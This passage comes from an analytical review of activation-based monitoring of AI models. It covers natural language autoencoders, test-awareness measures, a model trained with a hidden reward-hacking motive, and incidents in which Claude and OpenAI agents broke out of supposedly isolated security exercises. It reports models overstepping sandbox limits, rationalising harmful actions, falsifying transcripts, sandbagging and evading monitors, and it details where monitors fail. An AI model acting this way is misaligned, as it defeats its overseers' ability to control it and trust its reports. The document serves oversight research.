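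Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the NLA to measure unspoken awareness of being tested. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, generated an explanation for each token, and flagged the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any explanation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. They also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work by Anthropic staff, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

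The researchers treated those two as a noise level of about 4%. With so few transcripts, the true level could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence of awareness. More convincingly, the measure often fell, and never rose, when the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. It also rose when they added a direction for being tested and fell when they subtracted it, but this check is less independent because the NLA reads the altered activations.

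The measure can miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the blackmail evaluation, NLA explanations revealed this awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's own text did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens rarely came from the passage where the model discussed being tested. Even explanations for tokens next to that passage did not mention testing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often a model suspects a test. They add that linear probes might pass the same checks and would need much less compute.

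### Finding a planted motive

The findings from an audit of a real model can't be checked against a known answer, so the researchers also tested NLAs on a model with a known flaw. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a study of reward models, which grade answers during training. According to the documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

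An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find out why the model behaved so strangely. When it had an NLA and could talk to the model, it could succeed without seeing any training data. Earlier tools had not reliably allowed this. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They showed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

This is the best evidence that NLAs can do more than restate a transcript, but the researchers chose where to train the NLA using earlier work, which had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the network. Explanations from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through, where the researchers had placed their other NLAs, mentioned particular habits but not reward models. An auditor without that earlier work might have chosen the wrong layer and found nothing. When the agent could search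 the documents from the model's initial training, a plain text search did so well that the NLA added nothing.

### Invented details and running costs

NLA explanations contain many false statements. For example, one explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training. Broad statements about a text's theme were right more often than names or quotations, and statements that recurred across several neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once.

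Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure these errors only for statements about the text, which anyone can check. Auditors mainly want an NLA for statements about what the model has not written, and nobody knows how often those statements are false. The researchers therefore use the explanations to suggest hypotheses, which they test by other means.

A live monitor would not have time for that, and generating the explanations would also take too much compute. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to explain, so explaining every token of a 1,000-token answer means generating about 500,000 tokens with a model as large as the original. The researchers consider explaining every token impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours.

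An operator could reduce the computation by explaining only one activation from each exchange that a probe had already escalated. Anthropic's probe escalated 55,000 exchanges per million on Sonnet 4.5, so this would take about 27.5 million tokens per million exchanges, which may be practical. But the operator could not then check whether a statement recurs at neighbouring tokens, and recurrence is one of the few available signs that a statement is true.

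Activation oracles, a related tool, answer specific questions about an activation, such as whether the model is aware of being evaluated. A yes or no takes far fewer tokens than an explanation. Researchers train oracles on activations for which they already know the answers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLAs into oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%. The oracles also gave confident false answers. When asked why a model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. False answers like this are harder to spot than false statements in an NLA explanation, because the question already suggests what a plausible answer would be.

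### Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents

In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outsiders' systems during security exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three after a review of transcripts. Anthropic initially accepted that the models had mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation, because their reasoning repeatedly described it that way. In September the company withdrew that explanation as too strong and examined whether Claude Mythos 5's reasoning could be taken at face value.

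Most of the new evidence came from experiments with text. The investigators showed each tool result from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so in its reasoning for about 1%. The investigators also replayed parts of the transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged more often that they might be real, but only an explicit statement that it was on the public internet reliably changed its course of action.

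They then looked for signs of doubt in the activations, using NLAs and a simpler tool called the template lens. The lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. A close match to the average for "perhaps", for example, would suggest uncertainty even if the model wrote something more confident.

| What the investigators looked for | How often they found it | Comparison |
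|---|---|---|
| Words of doubt in the template lens, where Mythos 5's reasoning called the environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| NLA explanations calling the environment real, at actions where Mythos 5's reasoning called it simulated | 44 of 234 actions | – |
| Repeated NLA references to rationalising, in answers where Mythos 5 denied causing harm | 103 of 2,430 answers | – |
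| The same references, where a second model promised to stop if its target were real but carried on | 10 of 210 answers | none where it stopped |

The investigators counted references to rationalising only if they appeared at ten or more tokens in at least three of five repeated NLA runs, which guards against occasional fabrications. But even with this rule, as Anthropic acknowledges, the NLA output "building a justification for continuing" may only have described the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

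The comparisons are also weaker than they look. The 44 actions would mean more if Anthropic had run the same NLA on an exercise that really was simulated and counted how often its output described that environment as real. For the second model, a general-purpose research model, removing the 210 leaves only 15 of the 225 answers promising to stop. If those 15 were the comparison group, there would be about an even chance of finding no references among them even if the underlying rate were the same in both groups.

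Anthropic calls the white-box results for Mythos 5 "inconclusive on their own" and places more trust in the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions. The activation results agree with the text experiments, but the company would probably have reached much the same conclusion without the activation data.

Anthropic also checked whether its existing monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its offline text monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The cyber misuse probes, which scored only the models' actions, flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. But these probes detect hacking, which was the assigned task, so they would also have stopped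 a properly isolated exercise. Anthropic therefore leaves them off during such tests.

### What investigators read after the Hugging Face incident

The published investigations of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face relied on text. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their main evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, none of which contain activations.

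OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise describes reviews of chains of thought, actions and final outputs, and does not mention activations. The company had kept the weights of the main model involved, so it could have recomputed activations from the transcripts, but the post describes no such work.

Reading the text probably settled more questions here than it did for Mythos 5. Many of the agents had written that they were going beyond their task, so the investigators needed no other method to establish that those agents had recognised this. Activations would have been more useful for agents whose written reasoning was sparse or seemed inconsistent with the evidence available to them.

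The text monitors also did well in hindsight. OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but this test is generous because the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. The more basic failure was that OpenAI had not been running chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations at all. A probe would also have failed if it had not been running.

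### Problems that an audit misses

The language-switching case shows that an NLA can help find a real fault in a production model. It does not show how many other faults the auditors overlooked, or how often they read the NLA's explanations and learned nothing. Developers also choose which cases to publish, and attempts that find nothing seldom make good case studies.

Incidents sometimes reveal problems that earlier audits missed. Anthropic acknowledges that it had no warning of misconduct this severe from its pre-release testing of Mythos 5. The company had never tried a security exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Better tools for reading activations might not have helped, because the auditors had not put the model in a situation that produced the relevant activations.

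Researchers can measure how often an audit method misses flaws by testing it on models with planted flaws, as long as they plant enough. A method that found the flaw in each of ten independently built models could still have a miss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The NLA test used one model with one underlying motive, so it gives almost no information about the miss rate for other flaws.

### Records that a later investigation needs

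Investigators usually learn which activations they want long after the model has computed them. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company discovered it in August. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Developers who delete such intermediate versions to save space can no longer recompute their activations.

Recomputing activations also requires everything the model had in its context at each step, including hidden reasoning and tool results, so a complete list of actions is not enough. In long runs, the surrounding software periodically replaces the earlier context with a summary, and Mythos 5's answers about real-world harm changed abruptly after one of these replacements. If an investigator fed the full history back into the model, the activations for steps after a replacement would differ from those in the original run.

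Agents must also be unable to alter the record. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. If a transcript differs from what the model read and wrote, the activations recomputed from it will be wrong. A log made by the serving engine would be safer than one made inside the environment where the agent works.

Investigators also need searchable text to find the cases worth examining. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that included the fourth incident. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Generating 50 NLA explanations for each of the 481 million would have taken about 12 trillion tokens. Training data should be searchable too, because the cause of the language switching was in the data and the explanations only indicated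 where to look.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. An ordinary chat interface returns only text, so the developer would also have to give these experts access to activations, or extract the activations for them and let them check how it was done.

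## What developers and public bodies say about readiness

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved their interpretability researchers from trying to explain a model completely to working on nearer-term safety problems. The UK's AISI considers white-box methods promising but immature. These positions show what well-informed people expect to work, but they can't replace measured error rates, because they draw on experience that outsiders can't check and commercial interests may influence some of them.

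### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future, more general AI and looks for a proxy task, a version of the problem that researchers can measure on today's models. It tries simple methods first, such as prompting, probing, reading the chain of thought, or steering (adding a direction to the model's activations), and develops more complex ones only if these fail.

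One reason for the change is that models now recognise tests and hack rewards, which makes them more interesting to study because researchers can work on real examples of these problems. The other is disappointment with the progress of reverse-engineering, including the team's own. Feature dictionaries still reconstruct activations with a large error that "shows no signs of going away". Models can also compensate when a researcher disables a component, which makes the results of such experiments hard to interpret. Agents are harder still to study because their behaviour depends on many steps, tool results and randomly sampled tokens.

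Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to reconstruct the model's activations more accurately without using more features. They now regard this as a tactical mistake, because nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. They learned more from practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where autoencoder features did worse than a plain probe. Like Peng and colleagues, they still value sparse autoencoders for unexpected discoveries.

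Nanda and colleagues call reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and don't say it should stop. They want their own work to pay off within about ten years, so someone with a longer horizon could reasonably choose differently. They also warn that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that picked up only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark full of them but miss a model that deceived more subtly.

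### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. The team's main goal had been to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The two main applications are monitoring for misconduct that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

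Lindsey gives two reasons that directly concern monitoring. First, after incidents such as the break-ins during security tests, Anthropic needs to find out what its models were "thinking" and explain it publicly. Second, text monitors may become less effective as models do more of their thinking internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy white-box monitors.

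This announcement deserves some weight because Anthropic developed the current form of circuit tracing and had as much reason as anyone to keep full explanation as its main goal. But it is a plan for research and does not show that the new monitors work. Anthropic's published results from live probes are about misuse by users, not misconduct by the model.

### The decline of written reasoning

OpenAI has reported the same trend in GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. It could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage it had been asked to attempt. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and infers that evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is only partly reassuring, because Astra can do a lot of mathematics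 with no written working, and the range of tasks that need little written reasoning is growing.

OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company presents this as a sign of better alignment, and it may well be one, but a model that wrote less incriminating reasoning would also receive fewer flags from any monitor that relied on that reasoning. A monitor that did not depend on the chain of thought could help distinguish these explanations.

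Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, which quotes the remark, adds that such monitoring is still OpenAI's primary bet. The safety overview for Astra says the company wants to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring but also needs ways of auditing alignment that go beyond it.

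AISI's evidence is useful because it comes from outside the companies. During AISI's pre-release tests of new models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026) tracked the properties that make models monitorable. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

This makes a good case that developers will need something besides text monitors, but it doesn't show that probes can fill the gap. Most tests of probes for misconduct used smaller models, and the lies or sabotage in those tests were usually visible somewhere in the transcript.

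### AISI's view of white-box methods

In AISI's *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues draw on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities. They call white-box methods "a promising backstop" but not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. They report that developers have started to use simple tools, such as linear probes, for some production purposes, while auditors use more advanced techniques experimentally. They do not think the advanced techniques are ready for broad use where safety depends on them. The test results for probes, features and circuits fit this assessment well.

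The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, some of which would also affect white-box monitors. For example, if future models keep updating their weights between sessions, a probe could become outdated without a new release to prompt a test. The experts disagreed about how far models will develop concepts that people don't have. If models do develop them, a feature could represent something important but have no accurate label.

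Taylor, in a personal comment on the report, is fairly positive about the present, saying that AIs that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught and that white-box techniques are among the ways to find a hidden goal that a model is aware of. Taylor adds that problems the model is unaware of, such as an isolated backdoor, are usually much harder to find. AISI's December 2026 primer is less positive, describing many monitoring techniques as new, with effectiveness and limits that are "poorly understood".

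Taylor and colleagues ask developers to do three things:

- track and report changes in the properties that oversight relies on;
- design systems so that oversight remains possible;
- invest in newer methods as fallbacks in case the current ones get worse.

A developer could follow all of this advice without running a white-box monitor on live traffic. Asking developers to invest in a fallback is sensible while the technology is at this stage, because the work would produce the test results that operators lack.

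### The argument for understanding the whole model

Some researchers think the pragmatic approach gives up too much. Probes check only for known dangers, and a developer would have to know what the rest of the model does to be confident that it contains no others. No collection of probes can find unknown safety problems or anticipate those of models that nobody has built yet, though testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the field's original hopes included both.

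*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that incentives are also a problem. The pragmatic approach judges methods that read a model's internals against text-based methods that take less effort, so the research that survives is whatever scored well on the task, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding of the model. The essay considers natural language autoencoders a failure on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation, and the explanation may be invented.

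Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can measure understanding. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who had not been told the goal tried to find it. If detailed mechanistic knowledge is as valuable as its supporters believe, it should help people find such goals. These tasks seem like a good way to compare methods, but they don't fully answer the point about assurance, because an auditor who finds the planted goal still doesn't know whether the model has another one.

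The ambitious researchers also have a new reason for optimism. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the individual neurons of large models are much easier to understand than the field had believed. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because a single neuron often seemed to have several unrelated jobs. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Preliminary audits by Cammarata's company, Goodfire, now suggest that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. (These percentages count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.)

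Cammarata thinks the earlier studies misread their evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model, were interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, with no change in its size or training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret.

If this holds up, it could make circuit tracing much more practical. An investigator could trace influences between the model's own neurons, as Arora and colleagues did in their jailbreak experiment, without training a transcoder or dealing with its errors. But knowing what each neuron does is not enough to explain how they work together. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, so even 2% to 4% would be 33,000 to 66,000, and a good deal could go undetected among that many.

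Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. testingthewaters found the work convincing in many respects but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished architectures. The pragmatic case is clearly stronger for an operator choosing a monitor today. But the ambitious researchers are right that a model can't be shown to be safe in general just because its probes flag nothing.

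### The argument for written reasoning first

Other researchers would put more of the effort into keeping the chain of thought readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, argues that reasoning in human language gives monitors a rare chance to see an intention to misbehave, though such monitoring misses some misconduct. Because this opportunity may be fragile, the paper recommends that developers consider how their training and design decisions affect it.

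The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar case in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), and warns that technical and commercial pressures could end the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning. This is a good reason to act early, because developers can build better probes later, but it may be hard to make a model's reasoning readable again after several generations of training have made it less so.

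Developers also have practical ways to keep text monitoring effective. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match the abilities of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. A weak monitor also gained more from extra computing time when it could read the chain of thought. Asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the model's reasoning about them also improved monitoring.

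The main objection is that these measures may not last. Longer reasoning in a smaller model takes more computation overall, so a company under commercial pressure has a reason to choose the larger model. The measures can also conflict with other safety methods. The Frontier Model Forum notes that process supervision, which grades a model's steps as well as its final answer, might improve safety but could make the chain of thought less monitorable. Astra became less monitorable even though OpenAI had made preserving monitorability a core research goal.

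In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) says the main advantage of reading activations is that it does not depend on whether the model writes things down. But activations may be fragile too. Henry acknowledges an experiment in which researchers reduced a probe's catch rate to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

Developers can combine these methods. The position paper recommends using chain-of-thought monitoring alongside others, and Nanda, quoted by Henry, argues that interpretability adds value if it has some signal and its errors differ from those of other monitors. OpenAI combines methods internally, following its probes with a model that reviews the work, an agent that investigates, another automated investigation and finally people.

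The remaining disagreement is about budgets. To detect misconduct by the model, an operator who can read the chain of thought should probably monitor that first, because a reviewer can check what triggered the alert. Probes are worth adding when heavy traffic makes a text monitor too expensive, or when they catch cases in testing that the text monitor misses.

### Who can read the activations

Most businesses that use a leading model can't follow this advice, because they buy access to a closed model that returns only text. Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same inputs and reading its activations. This would in effect be a text monitor, like the probe that scored Gemini's transcripts. Open models avoid the problem in principle, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few customers could afford to run it themselves.

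Customers therefore have to rely on the developer's account or on outside evaluators, whose access has often been limited. METR staff reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report using only the internal version. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers who see only a report can judge its reasoning but can't measure a monitor's error rates.

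During the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, METR could not run the main model involved. Henry reports that OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not run it either. A later white-box investigation therefore requires that a model's weights be kept and that someone be able and permitted to load them.

Evaluators' access may soon improve. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Apollo Research has announced a pilot towards a similar arrangement with OpenAI. To check a probe properly, these evaluators would need its scores, its threshold and a sample of the traffic it did not flag. With only the activations, they could build a new probe but could not determine how well the existing one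 works.

Some useful facts require much less access. In its *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*, Redwood Research asks companies to publish independently verified figures on opaque serial depth, roughly how much step-by-step computation a model can do without producing readable text. Verification could rely on employee interviews and a way for staff to report false statements, so the company would not have to reveal the model's design. The figures would cover internal prototypes as well as released models. They would indicate how much a text monitor might miss, but not whether a white-box monitor would catch it.

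### Standards and legal duties

There is no agreed standard for when a white-box monitor is good enough. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) makes a useful start by proposing six claims for evaluators to test, including that monitors cover all of a developer's internal uses of its models, that they would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and that the monitors can be trusted. The coverage claim is particularly valuable because OpenAI's text monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. To turn the detection claim into a standard, somebody would have to decide what catch rate is acceptable, at what false positive rate, and against how determined an agent.

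Researchers haven't settled how to measure the monitorability of written reasoning either, although that problem is older and more familiar. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* explains that in many tests, researchers must judge from a model's output whether it misbehaved, then check whether its reasoning revealed this. The output is often ambiguous, so they use rules of thumb that produce wrong labels. Tests of deception probes have the same problem.

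UK AISI hopes to develop best practice with companies, which could later inform formal technical standards. It says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. This is probably wise for white-box monitoring at present, because a rule requiring a particular kind of probe could soon be out of date, and a developer could comply with it by running a probe that catches very little.

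The legal duties most relevant to monitoring appear to be general. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess and report catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*. The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring of some systems after they reach the market. TRENDS Research notes that NIST's voluntary risk management framework also treats monitoring after deployment as a core task. None of these is known to require developers to read activations, and text monitors may be enough to satisfy all of them. Developers should still check the current legal texts and any codes they have signed, because more specific guidance can be added later. For now, developers seem largely free to decide whether to run a white-box monitor and how much to disclose about its performance.
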